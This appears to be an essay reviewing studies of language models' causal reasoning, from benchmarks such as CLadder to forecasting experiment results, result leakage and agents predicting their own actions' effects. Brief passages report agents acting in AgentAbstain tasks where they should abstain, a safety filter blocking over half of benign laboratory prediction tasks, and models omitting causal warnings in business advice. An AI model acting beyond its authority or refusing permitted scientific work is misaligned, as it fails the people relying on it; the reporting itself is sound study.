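Bringing about gwet therefore lowers the chance of plim by 10 percentage points. Comparing the observed rates suggests the opposite. Zory is present in 80 percent of the cases with gwet and 20 percent of those without it, so plim occurs in 58 percent of the cases with gwet (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 10) but only 32 percent of those without it (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 20). A good test of formal reasoning needs questions like this one, because a model that ignores the causal diagram and compares the observed rates will get them wrong.

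### Causes that models already know

In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues tested GPT-4 on real causal relationships. They used the 108 Tübingen pairs of variables, such as an abalone's age and the weight of its shell, and asked which variable was more likely to affect the other. Given only the variables' names, GPT-4 chose correctly 97 percent of the time. The best program that worked from measurements alone scored 83 percent. GPT-4 also scored 92 percent, compared with 98 percent for people, on CRASS, a multiple-choice test of everyday counterfactuals, such as what would have happened if a woman had touched a fire.

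Some of the mistakes were strange. GPT-3.5 answered that an abalone's age affects its length, but not that it affects its diameter. GPT-4 concluded that a man who walked on a bed instead of on the street would be late.

To check for memorisation, Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 the beginning of each row in the Tübingen file and asked for the rest. It reproduced 61 percent of the missing cells and completed 25 percent of the rows without error, so it had been trained on the file. They then collected 67 new pairs from books published after its training data ended, and GPT-4 got 98.5 percent right. GPT-4 can't have memorised this second test but may well have known the facts. For example, one of the new pairs was battery capacity and ambient temperature, and engineers had written about batteries in cold weather long before the 2022 book that supplied the pair.

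Kıcıman and colleagues say that to succeed, a model must have memorised the relationship in some form and be able to turn what it memorised into an answer. A test of well-known causes measures only the second requirement. Obscure causes should be harder, and OLMo did better on causes stated more often in its training text.

Questions about recent events can test a model on causes it has not read about. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces CausalProbe 2024, a set of questions based on articles newer than the models' training data. Models did poorly on them, and the study concludes that they rely mainly on causal knowledge from training. However, a question about a recent event can require new facts as well as reasoning, and a wrong answer doesn't show which was missing. Adding general knowledge and a reminder of the goal to the prompts improved the answers,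 particularly on fresh and counterfactual questions, so the models may have partly lacked relevant knowledge.

Models can also fail to recognise a causal claim in a text they are given. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts*, Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues (2026) gave 13 open models short texts and asked whether each one stated a causal link. The best model averaged 49.6 percent. The rules were strict, so "Scientists believe X causes Y" did not count as causal because it only reports a belief. Some small models scored below 5 percent on what was essentially a yes-or-no question, which suggests that they often failed to give a usable answer. The test is therefore weak evidence about what models understand, and it does not measure what they remember.

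### Questions that memory cannot answer

Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder in 2023 to test formal reasoning without the help of memory. A program picks a causal diagram, a type of question and some probabilities, turns them into a short story, and calculates the yes-or-no answer. The standard set has 10,112 questions covering all three levels of the causal hierarchy. Some stories use familiar causes, some swap in an unrelated variable (the full moon affects the vaccination rate, for example), and some use only nonsense words.

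In 2023, GPT-4 answered 62 percent of the questions correctly, compared with about half for guessing. A prompt that listed the steps of a causal calculation raised its score to 70 percent.

In the same year, *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a benchmark that doesn't provide the causal diagram. Each question gives all the correlations among two to six variables, with no hidden variables, and the model must decide whether a causal claim follows. Suppose that A and B each correlate with C but not with each other. Only one diagram fits, in which A and B both affect C. But if all three correlate, and A and C become independent once B is known, three diagrams fit: A may affect C through B, C may affect A through B, or B may affect both. It is then possible that A affects B, but this doesn't follow from the correlations.

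All 17 models that Jin and colleagues tested did poorly. GPT-4 was right 65 percent of the time, while always answering that the claim did not follow would have been right 85 percent of the time. After training on more than 200,000 examples, the best model reached an F1 score of 0.95, but its score fell to 0.55 when the researchers reworded the claims and to 0.68 when they renamed the variables from A, B, C to Z, Y, X. The rules of inference don't depend on the variables' names, so the model had largely learned something other than those rules.

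Newer models do much better on CLadder. Many are reasoning models, trained to write out a long series of steps before answering. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2026) cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini scored between 89 and 92.2 percent, though on only 100 questions. Three graduate students averaged 94.8 percent on a sample of the same size.

Vamosi ran the full set with two smaller open models, Qwen3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and had them debate. One model answered, the other checked the answer for errors, and if they disagreed they exchanged up to two more messages. One question was whether talent affects hard work, given that both affect admission to an elite institution and that they have a correlation of −0.66 among admitted students. DeepSeek-R1 answered yes, citing the correlation. Qwen3's reply was that an admitted student who lacks one quality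 probably has the other, so selection on their common effect, which statisticians call a collider, is enough to explain the correlation. DeepSeek-R1 then changed its answer.

| Model | Familiar causes (%) | Unrelated variable swapped in (%) | Nonsense words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with listed steps (2023) | 69.3 | 70.1 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, first answer | 77.6 | 79.4 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3, first answer | 85.0 | 84.7 | 83.1 |
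| Qwen3, after debate | 89.5 | 91.2 | 87.9 |

If the models were relying on remembered facts, they should do much better on familiar causes than on nonsense words, but the differences are small. Counterfactual questions remained the hardest, and Qwen3 answered only 80 percent of them correctly even after debate.

### A program that ignores the diagram

CLadder's questions may be easier than they look. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new ones and trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, to answer them. It scored 87 percent using only superficial features, such as the length of the question, a few of the probabilities, and whether words like "increase" appeared, with no information about the causal diagram.

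The main reason is that many of the questions have no misleading confounder. When a question asks whether an action raises the chance of an outcome, comparing the first two probabilities usually gives the answer. This shortcut would fail on the question about gwet, but CLadder contains few questions like it.

The newest models in the audit did better than the random forest overall, but not on every type of question. The table shows reasoning models.

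| Type of question | Random forest (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86.8 | 94.7 | 93.5 |
| Average effect of an action | 96.8 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Correlation due to a collider | 100 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
| Counterfactuals with fixed rules | 48.6 | 94.0 | 93.4 |

Clarke and colleagues argue that the models have most likely seen CLadder questions in training and learned their patterns. Copies of the dataset are widely available online. Four open models scored between 52 and 64 percent before being trained on 16,000 of the questions, and each scored more than 94 percent afterward. This shows that exposure could produce high scores, but doesn't prove that it explains the scores Clarke and colleagues attribute to it.

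Some of their own results count against the explanation. Collider questions have the simplest pattern: one variable never affects the other, so whether the answer is yes or no depends only on the question's wording. A model that had absorbed CLadder's patterns should get nearly all of them right, but GPT-5.6 Sol missed 30 percent. The random forest did no better than chance on counterfactuals with fixed rules, such as the firing squad puzzle, while both OpenAI models got more than 93 percent right. The random forest's shortcuts therefore can't explain the OpenAI models' success on these questions.

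Clarke and colleagues also tried CounterBench, a separate test of counterfactual reasoning. All the commercial models scored about 50 percent, the same as guessing, and the researchers conclude that skill at CLadder does not carry over. But the random forest scored 79 percent on CounterBench, and the open models trained on CLadder scored between 59 and 72 percent. If the commercial models had learned the same patterns, they should have beaten chance too. Their prompt asked for a one-word answer, which may have lowered their scores.

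In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues removed parts of the questions. Deleting the background, the causal diagram or both lowered five leading models' scores by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed probabilities that the calculation needed, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. The researchers argue that a formal reasoner should have fallen to 50 percent, but a good guesser can also score higher than that. Suppose a question gives a 90 percent chance of recovery with a drug and omits the chance without it. The missing figure is probably lower, so "the drug helps" is the better guess. If both figures were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, guessing this way would be right three times in four. With every probability removed, a model could still guess from the story's subject. The experiment shows that models answer questions they should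 call unanswerable, but it doesn't show how they answer complete ones.

In the most worrying result, GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but was almost always wrong once the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". It was right only 8 percent of the time on a nearly identical question about other variables. This test seems to have used GPT-5.2 without its reasoning setting, which raised its score on questions of this type from 75 to 99 percent. Writing out the steps may make a model much less sensitive to wording, but the researchers did not repeat the deletions with reasoning turned on.

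### Training on causal problems

In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a harder set of problems called UniCo. They found that 58 percent of the intervention and counterfactual questions they first generated could be answered with a simpler calculation from a lower level of the hierarchy, and they discarded many of these. The final set has 18 types of question, written as symbols, Python programs or stories. Most require a number rather than a yes or no. GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model, averaged 46 percent.

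Training on about 67,000 of these problems raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 25 to 53 percent. On seven causal tests from other sources, UniCo-trained models beat models trained on two other sets of causal problems by an average of 8.1 percentage points. This suggests that the UniCo-trained models learned more than the patterns of one generator, though CLadder was among the seven tests.

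Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) report a larger gain in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*. Training raised their 14-billion-parameter model's score on the CaLM test from 27.2 to 93.5 percent, compared with 55.4 percent for OpenAI's o3. The training problems were made by the same method as the test, so the model could also have learned the test's conventions, and at least one of these looks wrong. In the example they print, an outcome has a 43.6 percent chance when traffic congestion is low and a 5.1 percent chance when it is high. The question is whether the outcome would have been more likely if congestion had been high instead of low. By these figures it would have been much less likely, but the answer key has "Yes". If the test uses the same convention, a model that reasons correctly will lose marks until it is trained to give the expected answer. o3 scored 30 percent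 on questions of this type.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, looked more closely at what such training changes. They gave language models complete structural causal models with ten variables and used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers. Models with at least 7 billion parameters improved on questions about observations and interventions. They made fewer errors such as treating an intervention as an observation, and did better even on levels of the hierarchy that they had not practised. A 3-billion-parameter model rarely reasoned successfully before training, and afterwards it answered without working through the steps. Reinforcement learning evidently strengthened a skill that the larger models must have acquired in earlier training.

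### What invented names refute

According to the "causal parrot" thesis of Zečević and colleagues, a model answers a causal question correctly only if it has read the answer. No text states the answers to CLadder's nonsense-word questions, such as the effect of gwet on plim for a newly generated set of probabilities. GPT-5.5 scored 94 percent on these questions, and shortcuts do not account for all of its success on the test. Along with the small network that answered counterfactuals nobody had written down for it, this is good evidence against the strict version of the thesis and shows that models can derive causal answers they have not read.

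These tests don't rule out a weaker version of the claim. When a model answers that altitude affects temperature, it is probably recalling a fact, and its success with invented words doesn't show that it derived the answer. Nor do the tests show that a model discovered the rules of causal inference by itself. Vamosi prompted the models to draw the causal diagram and identify the type of question, but they had to supply the formula from their training. Textbooks explain back-door adjustment in words and symbols, with worked examples, and a model can learn the method from them as a student does. Few students would have invented the method, but those who apply it correctly to new numbers are still reasoning.

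Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, argue that language models have no theoretical basis for identifying causes. A language model predicts each word from all the words before it, whereas a causal diagram relates each variable only to its direct causes. Their example is a text in which rain makes the ground wet and the wet ground makes people walk carefully. Once the ground is known to be wet, the rain has no further bearing on how people walk, but a model's prediction of the word "carefully" will still depend on the word "rained".

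This does show that good prediction doesn't guarantee correct causal conclusions. But the order in which a model produces words doesn't limit what they can express. People also write calculations from left to right, and those calculations can still follow the causal diagram.

High scores on formal questions do not conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem either, because the premises include the causal diagram and the model doesn't have to infer it from correlations. Lu and colleagues note that supplying a complete causal model reverses the usual order of difficulty of the hierarchy's first two levels. In their problems, questions about interventions took less work than questions about observations, because setting a variable is easier than working out what its observed value implies about its causes.

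Most practical questions require a model both to recall causal facts and to derive new ones from them. To estimate what a drug would do in a new group of patients, it has to recall or look up what affects what, and how strongly, before it can calculate the effect. Even if it reasoned perfectly from premises stated in invented words, that skill would not correct a false premise it had learned from a biased literature.

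### When the evidence doesn't support an answer

Every CLadder question has a correct yes-or-no answer, and the premises are meant to be sufficient to find it. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, criticises such tests because they leave out the question of whether the evidence justifies a causal conclusion. In ordinary work, people usually have to settle that question before they calculate anything.

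Okumura wrote six scenarios about companies that had adopted AI. Each described a correlation that could easily have another explanation, such as a confounder or reverse causation. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, received each scenario either as a question about research or as a request for business advice. A response counted as cautious if it withheld a causal conclusion and explained why. Depending on the model, 92 to 100 percent of responses to research questions were cautious, compared with 7 to 18 percent of responses to requests for advice. When the request was for a concrete recommendation or a justification, only one response in 200 was cautious.

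Kıcıman and colleagues had seen something similar in a conversation with GPT-4. A toy shop's sales had risen in December after a new advertisement, and GPT-4 pointed out that the holidays might be responsible. It suggested showing the old and new advertisements to different groups of customers. The owner then showed the old one to newspaper readers and the new one to people online, two groups that may differ in many other ways. GPT-4 did not mention this confounder and recommended the new advertisement because it had brought in more sales.

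After the models gave their business advice, Okumura added one sentence asking them to reconsider their judgment "from the perspective of causal relationships". Between 71 and 100 percent of the revised responses were cautious. The models could recognise the problem, although the added sentence contained a hint about what was missing. A manager may reasonably want a recommendation despite weak evidence, so the models' failure was leaving out the warning. The results come from only six scenarios in one area of business. Still, a model that can calculate the effect of gwet on plim may give no warning that a company's sales figures can't support the same kind of conclusion.

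## Predicting the results of experiments the model has not read about

Suppose a shop is about to run a randomised trial of new prices, and asks a model how much they will change the share of visitors who buy something. The answer is not in any text, because the trial has not happened yet. The shop has supplied no causal diagram or probabilities either, so the model can't calculate the effect as it could with gwet and plim. It has to rely on what it has learned about other prices, shops and customers. The trial will estimate P(y | do(x)), so forecasting its result means answering a question about an intervention. This makes forecasting the most direct test of whether models learn the effects of interventions from written records of other people's actions. If they do, they should forecast the effects of new interventions better than simple guesses do, and ideally better than experts.

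Economists often register a trial publicly before running it, describing the treatment, the participants and the outcomes they will measure. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave these descriptions to recent models that had no web access, and compared their forecasts with results released after each model's training data ended. Almost all the studies were randomised trials. GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much an outcome typically varies from person to person).

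Errors can be small just because most effects are small, so Vivalt also compared the model with two simple rules. After subtracting the chance error in the measured results, which nobody can forecast, the model's mean squared error was 0.0145, compared with 0.0383 for always forecasting zero and 0.0323 for always forecasting the average effect in the other papers. The study did not compare the models with human forecasters. It also covers only outcomes that the economists went on to report, from trials they had described in detail, and these may be the easiest to forecast.

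### Direction, ranking and size

A forecaster can be right about whether a treatment helps, about which treatment helps most, or about how much each one helps. Here are invented results for four messages that encourage people to get vaccinated, in percentage points:

| Message | Actual effect | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 8 |

The forecasts have the right direction and order, and their correlation with the actual effects is 1, but each is twice the actual effect. Their mean squared error is 7.5, the same as forecasting zero for every message. A health service could use them to choose the best message, but they could badly mislead it about whether any message was worth its cost. Halving the forecasts would correct them, but someone would need a few real results to discover that.

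In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 play the part of participants in 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people, and combining the two was more accurate than either alone. But according to Bickley, an economist who reviewed the findings, the effects GPT-4 predicted were about twice as large as the real ones. Possible causes, as with other simulated participants, are publication bias and too little variation in the answers.

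Newer models come closer to the right effect size when researchers ask them for it directly. In Vivalt's study, the lines relating the three newest models' forecasts to the results had slopes between 0.86 and 0.90, where the ideal is 1.

Slopes are easy to misread, however. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had language models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, then ran the changed programs. Five models predicted how much each change would affect the program's score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82 percent of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49). Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimated large changes in score, because a fitted line giving the average prediction for each actual change had a slope of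 only 0.61 for Opus 5.5 and lower slopes for the others.

This conclusion doesn't follow. The changes that turned out best did so partly for reasons no forecaster could have known, so even an ideal forecaster's predictions would fall short of them on average. It makes more sense to use the slope of the actual change against the predicted change. That slope is R² divided by the other slope, or 0.49/0.61 = 0.80 for Opus 5.5, and between 0.62 and 0.72 for the other models. By this measure, the models somewhat exaggerated the changes, but less than GPT-4 did with the survey experiments.

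### Models and experts

Laboratory results seem harder to forecast than survey results. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, gave AI agents descriptions of experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. Each agent had up to eight hours to search the web, run calculations and rank the options, for example additives by expected yield. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. On 100 tasks from recent papers, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.48, but its safety filter blocked more than half of them. GPT-6 Astra attempted all 100 and averaged 0.43. Across all the agents, a typical run put 64 percent of pairs of options in the right order. Letting GPT-6 Astra work almost five times as long did not raise its score.

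Tu and colleagues chose the tasks partly for their difficulty and did not test people on them, so a score of 0.48 can't show whether the agents are better or worse than chemists. Several other studies do include experts. In the best known, *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo, Rechardt and colleagues took recent neuroscience abstracts and wrote a second version of each with a different finding. Neuroscientists had to pick the real one. A language model's choice was the version to which it gave the higher probability per word.

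Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, compared GPT-4's predictions with those of 119 experts for a large experiment about emotions and gender. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used language models to predict which of two AI research ideas would perform better on a set of benchmarks. *SciPredict* (2026) covers experiments across the natural sciences.

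| Test | Measure | Models | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience abstracts | Correct choices between two | 81.4% | 63.4% |
| Emotions and gender | Correlation with actual effects | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| AI research ideas | Correct choices between two | 64.4% | 48.9% |
| Natural sciences | Correct predictions | 14–26% | About 20% |

The neuroscience figures reported in The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes* come from 171 neuroscientists. That test measures a preference between two texts, so a model could score points if the altered version read less naturally. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that even models trained on reversed text did very well on it, so success does not require reading as a scientist does. The comparison on AI research ideas used only 45 pairs. The model got 29 right, and the experts, voting in groups of five, got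 22. The experts did no better than chance, which shows how hard it is to predict what will work even in one's own field.

### Adding records of past experiments

A model may beat experts because of the text it was trained on or for some other reason. Comparing the same model with and without extra records of experiments is more informative. Wen and colleagues did this with 1,585 pairs of research ideas, each including at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. GPT-4.1 initially chose the better idea 51.9 percent of the time, and 77 percent after further training on 6,000 older pairs labelled with the better idea.

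They describe the first score as no better than guessing, but their marking was strict. They counted an answer as wrong if it changed when they swapped the order of the two ideas, so someone who tossed a coin each time would score only 25 percent. The same training raised the score of GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in 2021, only from 45.0 to 53.7 percent. The records evidently helped much more if a model already had knowledge of the field.

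*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) drew knowledge from more than 2,600 records of experiments on training and running language models. Adding this knowledge raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27 for new interventions in the same setting, and some of it also helped in other settings. It could help more than switching models or increasing the reasoning effort. In social science, *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, by Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, found that training models on 2.9 million responses from 210 past experiments improved the models' predictions for studies they had not seen. A model with extra training on neuroscience papers scored 86 percent on the test of altered abstracts, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*.

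In all these cases, the models learned from experiments that other people or programs had run. Most of the added records were much tidier than ordinary web text, since each paired a clearly described experiment with its outcome.

Some of models' skill at machine-learning experiments may come from reinforcement learning rather than from text. *TasteVal* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as human experts, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. The paper tested choosing experiments and learning from them, a skill a model could have acquired by practice. But no model has practised running field trials in economics or sending vaccination messages to thousands of people, so forecasts of those trials are better evidence of learning from text.

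### Results that leak

A model that has read a result may recall it instead of predicting it. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) measured how much recall affects models' predictions of whether 675 late-stage cancer trials would finish or stop early. Whether a trial stops early is a different question from whether the drug worked, since only 16 percent of the stopped trials in the full dataset had efficacy or futility as the stated reason.

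Given the full registry record, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.92 at distinguishing finished trials from stopped ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The record partly revealed the answer, because once a trial ends, the registry replaces the planned number of patients with the number who actually joined, which is usually lower if the trial stopped early. Without this figure, Claude still scored 0.90, but it could also identify many of the trials from memory. Given a description with no title or registry number, it produced the exact eight-digit registry number for 69 percent of the trials.

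Fezzi then used 136 trials that the registry first listed as finished or stopped after GPT-5.5's training data ended. GPT-5.5 scored 0.65 on these and Claude 0.72. Some of the drop may have occurred because the later trials were harder to predict. Claude's training data ended seven months after GPT-5.5's and could have covered 93 of the trials, but Claude's lead was no larger on those than on the other 43. Exposure to the trials in training therefore doesn't seem to explain why Claude did better.

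Some obvious precautions fail. Sorting the 675 trials by when their results appeared in the registry would not have exposed the problem, because all of them had reached their main completion date before Claude's training data ended. Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't work either. According to *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), those events can still improve a model's forecasts even when its answers don't mention them. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) found that later information still gets in when a model searches only documents from before a given date.

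*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) trained twin models on the same documents but exposed only one to the outcomes of the questions. Greater exposure raised that model's score, mainly on hard questions, so leakage can look just like exceptional forecasting skill.

The safest control is to use unreleased results. Tu and colleagues included 16 tasks from their own unpublished laboratory work, and 12 of the 13 agents ranked the options better than chance. Wen and colleagues' model was right 63.6 percent of the time about unpublished research projects, but this test covered only 35 ideas. GPT-4's correlations in the survey experiments also remained high for studies not yet public when its training data ended.

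Vivalt's trials had published results by the time of the test, so leakage was harder to exclude. Vivalt dropped papers whose findings had appeared earlier in talks, abstracts or news reports, then tried removing the papers each model had forecast best. Leaks should have been concentrated in those papers if they explained the models' success. With about half the papers removed, the models still did better than the average-effect rule.

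*CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests predictions of drug trial results that first became public after a fixed date. People checked 50 trials by hand for earlier reports, which could take four hours per trial, and found only one possible leak, a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn. On these trials, simple statistical programs did about as well as language models and sometimes better.

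### Good guesses without knowledge of the effect

*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78 percent accuracy on 276 field experiments from the economics literature. This figure means little unless we know how often the most common answer was correct. Researchers usually run experiments that they expect to work, and if 78 percent of the experiments in a test succeed, a program that always predicts success will also be right 78 percent of the time. The model could also have read some of the papers.

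Vivalt's average-effect rule addresses this explanation, because it captures the general tendency of treatments to work. The rule did no better when Vivalt coded every effect so that a positive value meant a good outcome. In half of the cases, Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would make the score worse. A ranking test also helps, because a model can't identify the best of ten catalysts just by knowing that experiments usually work.

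The wording of a question can also reveal the expected answer. A paper may describe its own new method at length and an older rival in two lines, so a model could choose by length alone. Wen and colleagues found a slight bias of this kind. But their model did about equally well whether the newer or the older idea had won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead it. The model could still have relied on cues that nobody tested.

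In economics, a trial's registration may include results from a small pilot study, and a forecast could then partly repeat what the researchers already knew. Vivalt found similar results after excluding the papers that reported pilot results.

Common sense is harder to rule out as an explanation. Most people could guess, without reading any experiments, that a friendly message persuades better than a rude one. GPT-4's forecasts were about as good as people's, so it may have used the same common sense. This would still be causal knowledge learned from text, but not necessarily from records of interventions. The comparisons with and without extra records are the best evidence that such records improve predictions.

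Agreement among models is weak evidence that a forecast is correct, because they may all have learned the same mistaken rule. In the laboratory tasks, the agents' rankings correlated 0.52 with each other but only 0.33 with the measurements. Many agents relied on the rule that a result would keep rising or falling as some property increased.

### Where forecasts fail

A high average score is a weak guide to how well a model will answer a particular new question, because accuracy can vary greatly even within one set of materials. When Tu and colleagues' agents ranked a series of battery electrolytes by how well they conduct electricity, all 13 agents scored between 0.89 and 0.95. When the agents ranked electrolytes from the same series by the range of voltages they can withstand, the scores were between −0.55 and 0.07. Conductivity was probably easier to predict because it depends largely on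 solvent properties that reference books list. In Bansal and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Astra's predictions accounted for 81 percent of the variation on one machine-learning task and 2 percent on another.

Models also have trouble predicting interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another, as when a reminder helps young people but annoys older ones. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites a large replication effort in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects in psychology experiments, but only 46 to 63 percent of the interactions. Training text may contain less information about interactions because writers can report that a reminder works without saying for whom. GPT-4 also often found effects where the original studies had found none. Chen, Hu and Lu found that experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas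 were especially hard to predict.

Surprising results are hard to forecast from past experience, so it matters whether a model can tell when its forecast is unreliable. The evidence is mixed. In the neuroscience test, models were more often right when they were more confident. Vivalt asked models for ranges that should contain the result 80 percent of the time, and for all but the oldest model, the ranges contained it 75 to 83 percent of the time. Errors also tended to be larger when the ranges were wider. But in *SciPredict*, models were right about 20 percent of the time regardless of their confidence, whereas experts' accuracy rose from about 5 percent on results they considered unpredictable to about 80 percent on those they considered predictable.

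Vivalt suggests that researchers concentrate their trials on questions where the forecasts are most uncertain. This would save money if the models' uncertainty is accurate. But if a model is confidently wrong, researchers who follow this advice will skip the experiment that would have revealed the mistake, and later models won't have its results to learn from.

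## What happens when others act and what happens when the model acts

Forecasting a trial means predicting what will happen when researchers act. A model that works as an agent has to predict the effects of its own actions, and even an accurate record of other people's actions can mislead it about those effects.

Suppose many forum posts report that restarting a server fixed a fault. A restart works in 90 percent of cases where the fault is a memory leak (a program gradually using up the computer's memory) and in 20 percent of other cases. Most posters checked the memory readings first, so nine in ten of those who restarted had a leak. Their success rate was 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 20, or 83 percent. A model reads the posts and then restarts its own server whenever a fault occurs. If 30 percent of its faults are leaks, its success rate is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 20, or 41 percent.

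All the posts can be true, with no failures hidden. The leak is a confounder, like the drought in Murcia. The model copied the authors' restarts but not how they decided when to restart. If it also checked the memory readings and restarted only for leaks, its restarts would work 90 percent of the time.

### Why someone else's success may not carry over

In the server example, the authors had information that the model lacked. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a more extreme case. A stock trader can tell whether a price is about to rise or fall, and always makes a profit. The records show only that each purchase and each sale made money. A model that copies the trades without the trader's information will forecast a profit every time, but it will buy and sell at random and make a profit half the time.

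Authors may also have had means and permissions that the model lacks. An engineer who restarts a server has the password and the authority to use it, and can walk over to the machine if it doesn't come back on, but few people mention this in a forum post. The model might be able to send the command but not to fix a server that stays off, or it might have the password without the authority to use it.

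Agents often fail to recognise when they should not act. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair had one version the agent should complete and one in which it should not act. The models' scores for handling both versions correctly ranged from 33.0 to 59.5 percent. On average, they scored 21 percentage points higher on acting than on abstaining. Training text could contribute to this gap, since people write about what they did more often than about what they decided not to do. Later training that rewards finished tasks could also contribute.

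People may also respond differently to a machine than to a human. Suppose a shopkeeper writes that a friendly phone call persuaded a supplier to deliver early. If an AI agent made the same call, the supplier might hang up or try to trick it. Some people might be franker with a machine than with a customer. Even a randomised trial of shopkeepers' phone calls would not show whether an AI agent's calls would work, because the effect depends partly on who is calling.

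### The model's own actions as evidence

After restarting the server, the model could make a second mistake by treating its own restart as evidence of a leak. Restarts in the posts are good evidence of a leak because people usually restarted after finding one, but the model would have restarted whether or not there was a leak, so its restart is no evidence of one. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that a predictor used as an agent must treat its own actions as interventions. If it treats them as observations, it will draw false conclusions about the world from its own choices.

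Suppose the restart fails. The two ways of updating then give very different answers:

P(leak | restart, failure) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 53 percent

P(leak | do(restart), failure) = (0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 5 percent

The first calculation is right for someone reading about an author's failed restart. A model that applied it to its own restart would still assign a leak a probability above 50%, and might waste hours looking for one.

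Douglas and colleagues give an example from ordinary text. A model that lacks the information to identify a paper's author outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. It then treats the name as if a well-informed writer had supplied it, and continues as though Maxwell's authorship were established.

The problem disappears if the model's input includes everything that the original actors used to decide. When the prompt includes the memory readings, the restart adds no further information about the fault, so both calculations agree. The network that Lampinen and colleagues trained to copy an expert experimenter could act successfully for the same reason. The expert's choices depended on experimental results that were in the network's input.

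### The shopper with the torn sack

A model trained on descriptions of how an action's effects vary from one agent to another still needs information about which agent it is. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each circuit, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* describes such beliefs as being about one's own position in the world rather than how the world is in itself.

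Suppose an agent reads in a manual that agents with read-only accounts cannot restart the server. This helps the agent only if it can tell that its own account is read-only. It has to learn that from its own situation, for example from its prompt or from a command that fails, because no amount of text about agents in general would be enough.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) applies Perry's point to language models' descriptions of themselves. It predicts that base models will fail to refer to themselves at all, because they only complete sentences. When a base model continues a forum post, "I" refers to the post's imagined author, who may well have the password. Released models do describe themselves, but their descriptions change with how the question is framed. Any stable sense of "I" in a model therefore probably comes from later training and its prompt.

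Philosophers disagree about whether such beliefs are special. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* quotes Cappelen and Dever's claim that the whole topic is "an illusion", and calls Perry's answer to them devastating. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) still holds that essential indexicals exist, at least in the sense he meant. An AI agent may not need a belief containing the word "I", but something has to connect the sentence about read-only accounts to the agent's next command.

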